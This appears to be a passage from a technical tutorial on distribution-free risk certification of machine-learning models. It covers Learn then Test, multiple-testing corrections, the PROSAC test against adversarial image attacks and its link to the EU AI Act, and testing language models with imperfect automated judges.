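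The weakness of fixed-sequence testing is that its result depends on the order of the tests. If the developer had started with the 20% cut-off, the first test would have failed and the procedure would have certified nothing. Bonferroni and Holm give the same result in any order. The tutorial *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) finds that fixed-sequence testing works well when the risk rises steadily, or nearly so, from one end of the list to the other. If the developer suspects that the safe settings lie in the middle, they can run several sequences from different starting points, as long as they divide ζ among the sequences.

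Sequential graphical testing is a more general scheme that includes all of these. Each candidate starts with a share of ζ, and when a candidate passes, its share goes to others according to rules fixed in advance. If the five cut-offs start with 0.01 each and the share of the first to pass is split equally among the other four, each of those now has 0.0125, which is Holm's second threshold. If the first candidate starts with all of ζ and the full amount moves to the next candidate after each pass, the result is fixed-sequence testing.

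### Any certified setting may be used

The main theorem of Angelopoulos and colleagues combines the two ingredients. If each p-value is super-uniform and the correction keeps the family-wise error rate at or below ζ, then

P(every certified setting has risk at most α) ≥ 1 − ζ.

The proof is immediate because the event in brackets fails only when there is a false certification. The guarantee is useful because it covers every certified setting. When all of them are safe, the developer can choose among them in any way, even by reusing the calibration data, without further correction. In the table, a developer who used fixed-sequence testing would probably pick the 10% cut-off, which sends the most answers of the four.

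If all of a developer's candidates are unsafe, the procedure certifies something at most 5% of the time, but every certificate it issues is false. So, as with a single test, the 5% limit does not mean that 95% of the certificates issued are true.

Farzaneh and Simeone also cover a more lenient target, the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of certified settings that are unsafe. This target allows more certifications and suits a developer who wants a shortlist for further study. It offers less protection to a developer who will deploy only one setting, because the best-performing setting on the list may be unsafe.

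A setting may also have to meet several limits at once. Angelopoulos and colleagues tune an object detector that has to find the objects in a picture, outline them and name them, with a separate risk limit for each task. They compute one p-value per limit and keep the largest. If the setting breaks any limit, the p-value for that limit is super-uniform. The largest p-value is at least as large as that one, so it is super-uniform too, and ζ does not have to be divided among the limits. PROSAC, the subject of the next section, uses the same reasoning when an attacker chooses the setting and every setting must therefore be safe.

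### P-values for graded losses

The exact binomial p-value works for passes and failures because the risk determines the whole distribution of the number of failures. Graded losses with the same risk can have different distributions. For example, a system that loses exactly 0.05 on every example has the same risk as one that loses 1 on 5% of examples and 0 on the rest, but the first always has an observed average of 0.05, while the second can easily have an average of 0.02. A p-value for graded losses therefore has to be valid for every distribution with the same mean, which requires a bound rather than an exact probability.

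The simplest such bound is Hoeffding's, whose formula appeared in the first section. Suppose the n losses are independent draws between 0 and 1 with mean R, and let r be their observed average. We want to limit the probability that r falls short of R by t or more. For any positive number s, this happens exactly when exp(sn(R − r)) is at least exp(snt). By Markov's inequality, the probability that a non-negative quantity reaches a given level is at most its expected value divided by that level, so

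P(r ≤ R − t) ≤ exp(−snt) × E[exp(sn(R − r))].

Because the losses are independent, the expected value on the right is a product of n factors, one for each example. Hoeffding showed that each factor is at most exp(s²/8), whatever the distribution of the loss. The right-hand side is therefore at most exp(−snt + ns²/8). Setting s = 4t minimizes this bound, giving exp(−2nt²).

The p-value is exp(−2n(α − r)²) when r is below α, and 1 otherwise. To check that it is super-uniform, let u be any number between 0 and 1, and let t = √(ln(1/u)/(2n)). The p-value is at most u exactly when r ≤ α − t. If a setting is unsafe, R is above α, so r must then be at least t below R. The probability of that is at most exp(−2nt²) = u.

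Angelopoulos and colleagues use a sharper version, the Hoeffding–Bentkus p-value, which takes the smaller of two bounds:

p = min{ exp(−n·h(min(r, α), α)), e × P(Bin(n, α) ≤ ⌈nr⌉) },

where h(a, b) = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)). Here Bin(n, α) is the number of failures in n independent trials with failure rate α, ⌈nr⌉ is the total loss rounded up to a whole number, and e is about 2.718. The first bound is a tighter form of Hoeffding's inequality. The second, due to Bentkus, is the exact binomial p-value multiplied by e, which is the price of allowing any distribution of losses between 0 and 1.

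The choice of formula can change the p-value greatly. If 300 examples have a total loss of 7 and α = 0.05, the simple Hoeffding p-value is 0.65 and the Hoeffding–Bentkus p-value is 0.043. If each loss were either 0 or 1, the exact binomial p-value would be 0.016, as in the table. The algorithm in *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing* (2022) can use either Hoeffding formula. Both are valid, but in this example a developer could certify the setting at the 5% significance level only with Hoeffding–Bentkus.

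Neither formula covers losses with no upper limit, such as the squared error of a forecast in dollars. For these losses, Angelopoulos and colleagues offer a p-value based on the bell curve, which is only approximately valid, and only for large samples.

### Labelling photographs and declining to answer

MS COCO is a collection of everyday photographs in which 80 kinds of object may appear. A classifier gives each kind a probability, and the setting is the threshold above which it lists that kind as present. The loss is the share of listed objects that are not in the picture, so a list of three with one mistake has a loss of one third. This graded loss can increase or decrease as the threshold rises. If a picture contains a dog but no cat, and the classifier gives dog 0.6 and cat 0.7, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.65 removes the correct label and increases the loss from one half to 1.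 Unlike earlier methods of this kind, Learn then Test does not require the risk to move in only one direction.

Angelopoulos and colleagues used 4,000 photographs for calibration and 1,000 for checking, with α = 0.2 and ζ = 0.1, and repeated the experiment over 100 random splits. They had 1,001 candidate thresholds, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.001. Bonferroni therefore compares each p-value with about 0.0001, while fixed-sequence testing uses 0.1. This makes little difference to which thresholds pass, because p-values shrink very fast as the observed average loss falls. By the Hoeffding–Bentkus formula, a threshold passes at 0.1 if its observed average loss is at most about 18.8%, and at 0.0001 if it is at most about 17.5%, a difference of little more than one percentage point.

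The effect on the output is correspondingly small. In a version of the experiment with α = 0.5, the median photograph got five labels under Bonferroni and six under fixed-sequence testing, and the 99.9th percentile was 24 and 26 labels. Longer lists are better here because the risk limit already caps the share of mistakes. Angelopoulos and colleagues report "large power improvements" over Bonferroni, but these results hardly support that claim. Their simulation supports it better. It had 5,000 data points and 1,000 settings, and only some settings in the middle were safe. With α = 0.15, fixed-sequence testing certified settings up to 0.53, while Bonferroni certified none. With α = 0.2, both reached 0.56. The choice of correction matters most when even the best candidates are only slightly better than the limit.

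In the second experiment, an ImageNet classifier declines to answer when its confidence is below a threshold. The risk is the error rate among the images it answers. Each answer is right or wrong, so Angelopoulos and colleagues use the exact binomial p-value, with α = 0.15 and ζ = 0.1. In the October 2022 preprint, they calibrate on 5,000 images and check the result on 45,000, again over 100 splits and 1,001 thresholds. If the classifier answers 4,000 of the 5,000 images at a given threshold, that threshold can pass with up to about 570 errors under fixed-sequence testing and about 517 under Bonferroni.

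Here the most cautious setting is a poor place to start a fixed sequence, because a classifier that answers almost nothing provides almost no data. With α = 0.15, even a classifier that makes no errors needs 15 answers before its p-value drops below 0.1, so a sequence that began at a threshold of 1 would stop immediately. Angelopoulos and colleagues avoid this by excluding thresholds at which the classifier answers on fewer than 25 calibration images.

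Choosing two settings together multiplies the number of candidates. In a third experiment, a classifier of small images has one threshold for rejecting pictures unlike its training data and another for how many labels to list. Together they give about a million pairs. With 8,000 calibration images and ζ = 0.1, the pairs chosen by graphical testing broke the risk limits in 10% of the random splits. This is the full failure rate that ζ allows, whereas Bonferroni's failure rate is usually well below it.

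All these guarantees apply to risk averaged over the whole population of inputs. Angelopoulos and colleagues call this a standard warning in their field, and add that all the errors could fall in one group of people or one kind of picture. If a fifth of the photographs are taken at night, a system that gets all of those wrong and no others still meets a 20% limit.

### Choosing settings for language models

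Reasoning models write a long chain of steps before they answer, and the operator pays for each token, a word or piece of a word. Stopping early saves money but sometimes loses a correct answer that the full chain would have reached. Dong, Qin and Shah (2026), in *When Does Learning to Stop Help?*, use Learn then Test to limit the share of questions lost this way, with α = ζ = 0.05. They test two families of candidates: one cuts every question off after the same number of tokens, and the other stops when a small classifier predicts that stopping is safe. Within each family, they test candidates in a fixed sequence from cautious to aggressive, using exact binomial p-values, and then deploy the cheapest certified candidate.

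Neither family always saves more tokens. With the model Qwen3-32B, the classifier saved 50.6% of tokens on school arithmetic problems, while the fixed cut-off saved 33.6%. On multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects, the classifier saved 19.2% and the cut-off 33.4%. An operator can test both families and use the better one, but each then gets only half of ζ.

On the arithmetic problems, which provided about 660 calibration questions, that split barely reduced the savings, and the combined procedure saved 49.8%. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the split reduced them sharply, from 19.2% with the classifier alone to 7.6% with the combined procedure. Halving ζ hurt more here than dividing it by a thousand did for the MS COCO classifier, because the science task had only 99 calibration questions. With that few, one lost answer gives a p-value of 0.039, which passes at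 0.05 but not at 0.025, so halving ζ reduced the number of permitted losses from one to none.

Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *StepCOPS*, choose among 24 language-model configurations, combining six models, two system prompts and two ways of generating text. Three other models score each answer from 0 to 100. They use a first sample of 4,000 prompts to propose a floor for each configuration, then a fresh sample of 2,500 to test the null hypothesis that at least 10% of its scores fall below that floor. The second sample must be fresh for the same reason as the second batch of votes in smoothing. The configuration with the highest average score came 18th when they ranked all 24 by their 10th-percentile scores.

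The experiment by Shihab and colleagues shows how many certifications are lost by using Bonferroni instead of Holm. Over 500 trials with the same p-values and ζ = 0.05, Holm certified an average of 10.8 floors per trial and Bonferroni 7.4. Holm left the developer with no usable configuration in 2.4% of trials, compared with 5.6% for Bonferroni. The certificates cover the three models' scores, which Shihab and colleagues say do not measure human safety.

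Jia and colleagues set two confidence thresholds together for a question-answering system that can answer directly, look up documents or decline. They consider Bonferroni too conservative for a dense grid of threshold pairs, because neighbouring pairs make nearly the same decisions and safe pairs tend to lie next to each other. They instead use graphical testing, and use 40% of the calibration data to find a good starting point. With ζ = 0.1, the observed error rate exceeded α in fewer than 10% of random splits.

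Plain Bonferroni can be hard to beat when there are few candidates. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes another method for deciding which answers a language model should keep, and compares it with Learn then Test using 20 candidates, each tested at level ζ/20. Learn then Test kept more answers in 51 of 60 comparisons and fewer in six. It also gives a stronger guarantee because it certifies the particular threshold the developer will use, while the proposed method controls risk only on average over possible calibration sets.

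Every one of these certificates assumes that future inputs come from the same source as the calibration set. Dong and colleagues tested what happens when they don't, by calibrating a stopping rule on one set of questions and using it on another. In 18 of 44 such pairs, the rule lost the answers to more than the permitted 5% of questions. Recalibrating on the new questions brought the loss back under the limit in every pair, but that requires new questions with known answers. Dong and colleagues recommend that operators regularly run full reasoning on a labelled sample of live traffic and recalibrate when the share of lost answers exceeds the limit. An operator who checks repeatedly needs a test that stays valid however often the results are checked, and the last of the seven cases uses such tests.

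## PROSAC: certifying a classifier against an attack with many settings

With Learn then Test, one safe setting is enough because the developer picks it, but when an attacker picks the setting, every available one has to be safe. Programs that alter photographs to fool image classifiers have settings such as how far to change the picture at each step, and the same program may fool a classifier on few images with one setting and on many with another. *PROSAC*, short for "provably safe certification", introduced a test for this situation (Liu, Zhi and colleagues, 2024; conference version by Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2025).

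The null hypothesis is that at least one setting of the attack pushes the model's risk above α. Rejecting it supports the claim that the risk stays at or below α at every setting. This claim covers a population of photographs but only one attack, whereas a smoothing certificate covers every small perturbation of a single photograph.

### What counts as a failure

The tester fixes the model, the attack program and a budget, which is the largest change the attack may make to an image. Liu and colleagues measure that change either by the length that researchers use for smoothing or by the largest change to any single colour value. An image counts as a failure if the model labels the original correctly and the attacked version wrongly.

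The adversarial risk R(λ) is the probability that the model fails on an image from the population when the attack runs with settings λ. Most attacks also use random numbers, and the probability averages over them. The maximum adversarial risk R* is the largest R(λ) over a finite list of settings, and the model is safe if R* is at most α. The settings do not include the budget, because an attacker who could change the image without limit would always succeed.

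An image that the model mislabels without an attack never counts as a failure. A classifier that mislabels 25% of ordinary photographs could therefore mislabel up to 35% of attacked ones and still meet a 10% limit on adversarial risk. One that mislabels everything has an adversarial risk of zero and would get a certificate, so a buyer also needs to know the ordinary error rate.

R* also assumes that the attacker uses the same settings on every image. Suppose one setting fools 8% of images and another fools a different 8%. R* is then 8%, but an attacker who tries both settings on each image fools 16%. Liu and colleagues say their guarantee holds however the attacker chooses the settings, but this is true only if the attacker chooses once for all images. To cover the stronger attacker, the tester could count an image as a failure whenever any setting fools it, and run a single binomial test.

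### Taking the largest p-value

The test has three steps:

1. State the null hypothesis that some setting on the list has R(λ) above α.
2. Attack every image in a calibration set with each setting, count the failures, and compute a p-value p(λ) from each count. Call the largest of these p*.
3. Certify the model if p* is at most ζ.

Suppose an attack has three settings, which fool the model on 79, 74 and 60 of 1,000 images. With α = 0.10, the exact binomial p-values are 0.013, 0.003 and below 0.0001. The largest is below ζ = 0.05, so the tester certifies the model. If a fourth setting fools the model on 90 images, its p-value is 0.158 and the tester refuses the certificate, however well the model did against the other three.

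To prove that p* is super-uniform, assume the null hypothesis is true. At least one setting then has a risk above α. Pick one and call it λ₀. The tester doesn't know which setting this is, but it is the same whichever images end up in the calibration set. Since p* is the largest p-value, it is at least p(λ₀), so it can be u or less only if p(λ₀) is too. Therefore

P(p* ≤ u) ≤ P(p(λ₀) ≤ u) ≤ u,

where the last step holds because λ₀ is unsafe and its own p-value is super-uniform. The proof works for any dependence among the p-values, which matters because they all come from the same images. Angelopoulos and colleagues used the same argument for one setting that has to meet several risk limits.

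Liu and colleagues' proof contains a small error. They bound the chance that p* is at most ζ by the largest of the settings' individual chances of passing, and state that each of these chances is at most ζ. That is true only if every setting is unsafe. A setting that fools almost no images passes nearly every time, so the largest chance can be close to 1. The theorem is still correct, because the argument needs only one unsafe setting.

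This test needs no correction for multiple testing, although it may involve hundreds of tests. Learn then Test needs a correction because a developer with 20 unsafe settings has 20 chances of a lucky pass. PROSAC would falsely certify the classifier only if all 20 passed. If each passes 5% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all 20 pass is 0.05²⁰. Adding settings to the list cannot lower p*, so it cannot make a false certification more likely.

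Extra settings do reduce power. If a safe model had a 70% chance of passing each of 20 independent tests, it would pass all of them less than once in 1,000 attempts. In practice the tests use the same images, and different settings tend to fool the model on the same ones, so the loss of power is much smaller.

### The exact test against the bound

Liu and colleagues compute each p(λ) with the Hoeffding–Bentkus formula from Learn then Test, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs with α = 0.10 and ζ = 0.05. That formula allows for graded losses, but an attack on an image either succeeds or fails, so the exact binomial p-value can be used instead. For a single setting, the table compares these two p-values with those from the sharper and simpler forms of Hoeffding's bound.

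| P-value | Most failures that still pass | Chance of certifying a model just above 10% risk | Chance of certifying a model with 8% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact binomial | 84 | 4.9% | 70% |
| Hoeffding–Bentkus | 80 | 1.8% | 53% |
| Hoeffding, sharper form | 77 | 0.7% | 39% |
| Hoeffding, simple form | 61 | under 0.01% | 1% |

Near the threshold, the Hoeffding–Bentkus p-value is exactly e (about 2.7) times the binomial one. With 82 failures, the binomial p-value is 0.030 and the Hoeffding–Bentkus one is 0.082. A tester using the bound would need roughly 1,450 images to certify the 8% model as often as the exact test does with 1,000.

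The looser bound makes false certifications rarer, as the third column shows, but a tester can get the same protection from the exact test by lowering ζ to 0.018, and can then report the level actually used. The looser bound has no other advantage when the loss is only pass or fail.

In part of the experiments, the loss on an image can fall between 0 and 1, which rules out the binomial p-value. For SquareAttack, an attack that changes random square patches of the picture, Liu and colleagues averaged the results of ten runs with different random numbers. If the attack fooled the classifier in three of the ten runs on an image, the loss for that image is 0.3. The tester could instead run the attack once per image and use the exact binomial test.

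The choice of formula probably changed one reported verdict. Against the NES attack (described in the next part), the p-value for the ResNet-50 network was 0.029 at a budget of 0.16 and 0.134 at 0.17, so the larger budget failed. Dividing 0.134 by e gives 0.049, so the larger budget would have narrowly passed the exact test.

### Searching for the worst setting

Testing one choice of settings means attacking all 1,000 images, which is slow for a large network. If the attack has two settings that can each take many values, the tester cannot try every pair of values, so Liu and colleagues search for the pair with the largest p-value.

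PROSAC demonstrates the search on natural evolution strategies (NES), an attack for someone who can see a model's output scores but not its weights. NES adds small random changes to the picture and uses the resulting changes in the scores to estimate which direction will do the most damage. It then moves the picture a step in that direction and repeats. The two settings are the size of the random changes and the size of the step.

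The search algorithm, GP-UCB, estimates the p-value at every setting and how uncertain each estimate is. In each round, it tests the setting where the estimate plus β times the uncertainty is highest, then uses the result to update the estimates for that setting and its neighbours. A large β sends the search into unexplored regions, and a small one keeps it close to the worst settings already found. Liu and colleagues used β = 0.1 and 50 rounds. The attack's two parameters could each range from 0.00001 to 0.1, but the nine starting points all lay in a rectangle covering 2% of that square.

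If the search misses the worst setting, the p-value is too small and can lead to a false certificate. Suppose the worst setting fools the classifier on 12% of all images, but every setting the search tries fools it on 7% or fewer. The model is unsafe, yet one of the 7% settings on its own would pass the Hoeffding–Bentkus test about 90% of the time. In Learn then Test, a poor search doesn't invalidate the guarantee, because a developer who overlooks a good setting only ends up with a worse product.

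To allow for this, Liu and colleagues compare the search's estimate of p* with a stricter threshold, ζ′ = ζ − ε − δ. Their theorem assumes that the estimate is more than ε too low with probability at most δ. Otherwise, an estimate of ζ′ or less means that p* is at most ζ′ + ε, which happens with probability at most ζ′ + ε for an unsafe model. An unsafe model therefore passes with probability at most ζ′ + ε + δ, which equals ζ.

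The difficulty is that nobody can compute ε. Up to an unstated constant, it is

B√(γ/T) + √(γ(γ + ln(1/δ))/T),

where T is the number of rounds, γ measures how much T tests can reveal about the p-values, and B limits how sharply the p-value may change from one setting to the next. The tester doesn't know B. It may be large, because failures come in whole numbers and the p-value jumps whenever one more image fails.

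If B, γ and the unstated constant are all 1 and δ is 0.01, then ε is 0.48 after 50 rounds. This puts ζ′ far below zero, so no model can pass. It would take about 7,100 rounds just to bring ζ′ up to zero. The true constants may be better or worse. Liu and colleagues interpret their results with a threshold of 0.05, which is correct for the fixed attacks, since there is nothing to search, but the theorem does not justify it for NES.

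The estimate also tends to be too low. The algorithm returns the average of the p-values from all the rounds, because the theory of GP-UCB bounds the average. If half of the 50 rounds gave 0.001 and the other half 0.09, the average would be 0.0455, below 0.05, even though 25 of the results were too high to pass. Reporting the largest p-value found would be safer and would take no extra computation. Apart from random noise in the evaluations, the largest value is never below the average, so any threshold that is valid for the average is also valid for the largest value.

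A more modest approach avoids the unknown constants. The tester lists, say, 100 pairs of settings in advance, tests every one, and compares the largest p-value with ζ itself. The certificate then covers only those 100 pairs, but the guarantee for them is complete.

### Twelve classifiers and three attacks

The 2024 experiments covered twelve networks. Six had ordinary training on ImageNet. Three of these were different sizes of ResNet, an older design that scans a picture for local patterns. The other three were different sizes of vision transformer (ViT), which divides the picture into patches and relates them to one another. Three more networks were transformers from the CLIP family, which first learned from a larger collection of pictures without ImageNet's labels. The last three were ResNet-50 networks trained on attacked images, a standard defence.

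Besides SquareAttack and NES, Liu and colleagues used AutoAttack, a set of four attacks, most of which need access to the network's weights. They ran AutoAttack and SquareAttack with default settings, so each attack's list of settings has one entry and p* is an ordinary p-value. Only the NES experiments tested the search over settings, and they tabulate NES results for only one network, ResNet-50.

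PROSAC certified networks with ordinary training only against tiny perturbations. Against AutoAttack, it certified the smallest ResNet up to a perturbation length of about 0.027 and the smallest transformer up to about 0.022. If colour values run from 0 to 1, as they usually do, a perturbation of length 0.027 can change one colour value by about 7 of its 255 steps. PROSAC certified ResNet-50 up to 0.16 against NES and up to a greater length against SquareAttack.

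All the networks held up better against SquareAttack than against AutoAttack, which was almost inevitable because SquareAttack is one of the four attacks in AutoAttack. The networks trained on attacked images, a method meant to make them more robust, passed at larger budgets than the ordinary ResNets. The CLIP transformers were more vulnerable than the ordinary transformers even though they were trained on more data, and Liu and colleagues do not explain why.

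Feng and colleagues also conclude that transformers are generally more robust than ResNets, and that larger transformers are more robust than smaller ones. The medium and large transformers passed at wider ranges of budgets than any ordinary ResNet. But the small transformer did worse than the smallest ResNet against AutoAttack, and size seemed to make little difference among the ResNets. At a budget of 0.026, the smallest ResNet got a certificate and the two larger ones did not. In their abstract, they nonetheless extend the finding to "large models" in general.

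These comparisons are weaker evidence than the certificates. A model with 80 failures passes while one with 81 doesn't, and refusing a certificate isn't evidence that a model is unsafe. A proper comparison would test the difference between two models on the same images. The definition of a failure can also favor a less accurate model, because it has fewer correct predictions for an attack to change. This may partly explain why the smallest ResNet did so well.

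A tester can validly report the largest certified budget for a single model by starting with the smallest budget and stopping at the first failure, since this is fixed-sequence testing. But a buyer who looks through all twelve models and picks one with a certificate is choosing among tests, as the developer does in Learn then Test, so the twelve p-values need a multiple-testing correction.

### What "(α, ζ)-safe" describes

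Liu and colleagues call a model (α, ζ)-safe if

P(the test certifies the model, given that R* > α) ≤ ζ.

This is the false certification rate, which is a property of the test. Even a model with a risk of 60% satisfies the inequality, because a valid test seldom certifies it. Taken literally, the definition makes every model tested with a super-uniform p-value (α, ζ)-safe, whatever the result. In their experiments, Liu and colleagues instead call a model (α, ζ)-safe when its p-value is below ζ. It would be clearer to say that such a model "passed a test with risk limit α at significance level ζ".

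They also say, more loosely, that the model's risk is below α with probability higher than 1 − ζ. (Their introduction says "higher than ζ" instead, which would mean only higher than 5%.) Many readers will take the 1 − ζ version to mean that a certified model is safe with probability 95%. In an AIhub interview, *Provably safe certification for machine learning models under adversarial attacks* (2025), Feng encourages that reading by calling ζ a confidence level that ensures "we're really sure about that risk limit".

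The 59-prompt test from the first section shows why the reading is wrong. That test certifies a model just above the 5% limit 4.85% of the time, and a model with a risk of 1% about 55% of the time. Suppose developers submit 1,000 models, each of one type or the other:

| Unsafe models submitted | Unsafe models certified | Safe models certified | Share of certificates that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
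| 100 | 5 | 497 | 1% |
| 500 | 24 | 276 | 8% |
| 900 | 44 | 55 | 44% |

Every row has the same test, threshold and guarantee. In the last row, 44% of certified models are unsafe. The share of false certificates depends on how many unsafe models developers submit and on the test's power, neither of which ζ determines.

In the first row, 99% of certified models are safe, which is more than the 95% in the gloss. That figure is high mostly because 90% of the models developers chose to submit were safe before testing. To state the probability that a certified model is safe, a certifier has to estimate the share of submitted models that are safe and defend that estimate separately. The last row should worry a regulator more, since developers who have failed once have good reason to make small changes and apply again.

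### Other attacks and larger budgets

In the same interview, Feng describes PROSAC as a way to certify that a model can withstand "any kind of attack, not just a few specific ones", but the theorem covers only one attack program with one budget and one way of measuring the change. A certificate against NES at a budget of 0.16 doesn't cover AutoAttack, or NES at a budget of 0.17. The tester could list several known attacks and take the largest p-value across them, and the proof would still hold, but the list couldn't include attacks that nobody has invented yet. A smoothing certificate doesn't have this weakness for perturbations within its radius.

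The limit α = 0.10 is also generous. Feng's example of the danger is a self-driving car that misreads an altered stop sign, and a classifier could meet this limit even if an attack made it misread one stop sign in ten. A stricter limit is feasible to test, since with 1,000 images and the exact test, a model can qualify for a 1% limit if no attack setting fools it on more than four images. Even then, the failures could all be stop signs, because the risk is an average over all kinds of photograph.

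### The claim about the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act regulates AI systems according to how much harm they could do, with detailed requirements for those it classes as high-risk, such as systems used in recruitment or medical devices. Liu and colleagues argue that PROSAC is "suitable to satisfy the requirements of the AI Act". They cite Article 9, which calls for testing against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that the provider sets beforehand, and Article 15, which requires robustness against attacks. α and ζ are thresholds of the kind Article 9 describes. When they wrote, the Act was still a proposal, late in the legislative process.

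The European Commission's *Article 15* partly supports them. It requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their outputs, and it lists adversarial examples, inputs designed to make a model err, among the threats that providers must address where appropriate. But it requires only an "appropriate level" of robustness and gives no number that could serve as α or ζ. It doesn't specify measurement methods either, but requires the Commission to encourage their development. Liu and colleagues also write that providers must disclose levels of both accuracy and robustness to users, but *Article 15* requires this only for accuracy.

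No provider has to meet these requirements yet. They were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect in July, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The main reasons were that technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the responsible authorities. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* reports that work on the European standards is continuing. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that the new dates will hold even if the standards are late again, because the law does not make the dates depend on the standards.

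The same regulation gives some providers another route. If a system falls under the EU's separate law on the cybersecurity of digital products and meets its conditions, the EU now treats the system as also meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. Its provider may never need to estimate an adversarial risk for this purpose.

A PROSAC certificate could still be useful evidence in a provider's technical file, since it states a risk limit, an error rate and the attack used in the test. Whether it would be enough is still open, and statistics cannot settle it. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte et al. find shortcomings in the Act's provisions on both subjects and offer their analysis to help the people drafting the standards and measurement methods. Those people, or the authorities that apply their work, would have to decide which attacks a provider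 must test, at what budget, and what percentage of fooled images is too high.

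## Certifying a language model with an imperfect automated judge

A tester using PROSAC can count failures automatically, because every photograph comes with a correct label. A language model's answers usually have no such label, so someone has to read each one and decide whether it is acceptable. This is slow and expensive, and many developers now give the job to a second language model, called a judge. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes how to certify a model with a judge that makes mistakes. Three members of the team had also worked on PROSAC. The null hypothesis is again that the model's risk is above α, but a failure is now an answer that a human reviewer would reject.

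Counting a judge's flags as failures can lead a tester to certify a model that fails too often. Suppose a judge flags 60% of the bad answers and 1% of the good ones. If 14% of a model's answers are bad, the judge flags only 9.3% of all answers. With α = 0.10, ζ = 0.05 and 10,000 answers, the tester would certify this model about 80% of the time.

Feng and colleagues use two random samples of the model's answers. People and the judge both label every answer in the smaller sample, which shows how often the judge errs. Only the judge labels the larger sample.

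### From a limit on failures to a limit on flags

The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of bad answers it flags, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of good answers it flags. If the model's risk is R, the judge flags this share of all answers:

R_J = TPR × R + FPR × (1 − R) = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × R.

As long as TPR is above FPR, the flagged share rises with the risk. The risk is therefore above α exactly when the flagged share is above

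α′ = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × α.

For a judge with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.05, a risk limit of 0.10 becomes a flag limit of 0.135, because the judge correctly flags 9% of the answers from a model at the risk limit and mistakenly flags another 4.5%.

Both rates depend on the model as well as the judge. A better model may make subtler mistakes, which the judge misses more often, so a tester has to measure the rates again for each new model. The small and large samples must also come from the same source.

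### Allowing for errors in the judge's measured rates

Suppose the small sample has 500 answers, of which people reject 50 and accept 450, and the judge's measured rates are the 0.9 and 0.05 above. The judge then labels 10,000 more answers. The tester needs a cut-off somewhat below 0.135, because both the flagged share and the measured rates contain sampling error. For ζ = 0.05, Feng and colleagues set it at α′ − 1.645 × √V, where

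V = α′(1 − α′)/10,000 + α² × TPR(1 − TPR)/50 + (1 − α)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/450.

The first term is the variance of the flagged share for a model at the limit. The other two account for error in the estimates of the judge's TPR and FPR. The formula weights the variances of these estimates by 0.1² and 0.9² because an error of one percentage point in the TPR moves α′ by 0.1 points, while the same error in the FPR moves it by 0.9. It uses 1.645 standard deviations because a draw from a normal distribution falls further than that below its mean 5% of the time.

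Here V is 0.000115 and its square root is 0.0107, so the cut-off is 0.117. The tester certifies the model if the judge flags fewer than 11.7% of the 10,000 answers. The p-value is the probability that a draw from a standard normal distribution falls below (flagged share − α′)/√V. If the judge flags 11.5%, the p-value is 0.031.

A tester who treated the measured rates as exact would keep only the first term of V. The cut-off would rise to 0.129, and the p-value for the same 11.5% would fall to about two in a billion. But the measured rates would still contain errors, so a model right at the limit would pass about 30% of the time instead of 5%.

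About three quarters of V comes from the FPR, and only a tenth from the 10,000 judged answers. Even an unlimited number of judged answers would raise the cut-off only from 0.117 to 0.118. A tester who wants more power needs more human labels or a judge that raises fewer false alarms.

### When the judge improves on human labels alone

The tester could also ignore the judge and run an ordinary test on the 500 human labels. Feng and colleagues work out when the judge gives more power. With large samples and far more judged answers than human labels, it does so if and only if

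(TPR − FPR)² > [α² × TPR(1 − TPR)/R + (1 − α)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/(1 − R)] / [R(1 − R)].

In the example, this holds only if the model's true risk is above about 8%. The proof simplifies the cut-off of the human-only test; with the tests' actual cut-offs, the figure is about 7%. Since the limit is 10%, this judge helps only with models that barely meet it. To help with a model whose risk is 5%, a judge with the same TPR could wrongly flag at most about 2% of good answers. The method therefore needs a better judge when the model is safer.

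The experimental results are consistent with this. In simulations with α = 0.25, 100 human labels and 10,000 judged answers, a judge with a TPR of 0.95 and an FPR of 0.05 clearly reduced missed certifications. With an FPR of 0.50, it did the same as the human labels alone or worse. According to the formula, if the model's risk is 20%, a judge with the same TPR stops helping at a much lower FPR, about 0.15.

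Feng and colleagues then used three datasets with human labels. Jigsaw contains online comments labeled as toxic or not, and Hate Speech Offensive contains tweets. The researchers tested two small language models, with half a billion and one billion parameters, on classifying these texts and counted each wrong classification as a failure. The third dataset, SafeRLHF, contains answers from Alpaca-7B, an older chat model, each labeled as safe or unsafe. The judges were four larger open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. For each pair of model and judge, the researchers drew new samples 1,000 times.

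They report that false certification stayed within 5% throughout. Using the judge clearly improved on human labels when the judge was capable or the classifier under test was weak. On Jigsaw, they got the best results by prompting the judge in two different ways and counting an answer as bad only if both verdicts said so. They present these results as curves without exact figures, and 1,000 trials cannot reliably distinguish a 5% error rate from a 6% one. The models also failed often, with one classifier getting 41% of the tweets wrong. This provided plenty of failures for measuring the judge, but someone testing a modern chat model may not have as many.

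### Prediction-powered inference

The method of Feng and colleagues discards useful information because it uses the human labels only to evaluate the judge. In the worked example, people rejected 50 of 500 answers, and that 10% rejection rate is itself an estimate of the model's risk.

Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced prediction-powered inference (PPI) in 2023. It combines a large sample labelled by the judge with a small sample labelled by both the judge and people. Suppose the judge flags 11% of the large sample. In the small sample, the judge flags 12% and people flag 8%, so the judge seems to overcount by four percentage points. PPI subtracts these four points from 11% and estimates the risk at 7%.

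The same estimate can be written as 8% + (11% − 12%). The judge flagged 12% of the small sample and 11% of the large one, which suggests that the small sample contained more bad answers than usual, so the human figure of 8% should come down a little. A later version, PPI++, multiplies this adjustment by a weight that depends on how closely the judge's verdicts follow the human ones. With a weight of 0.6, the estimate is 7.4%.

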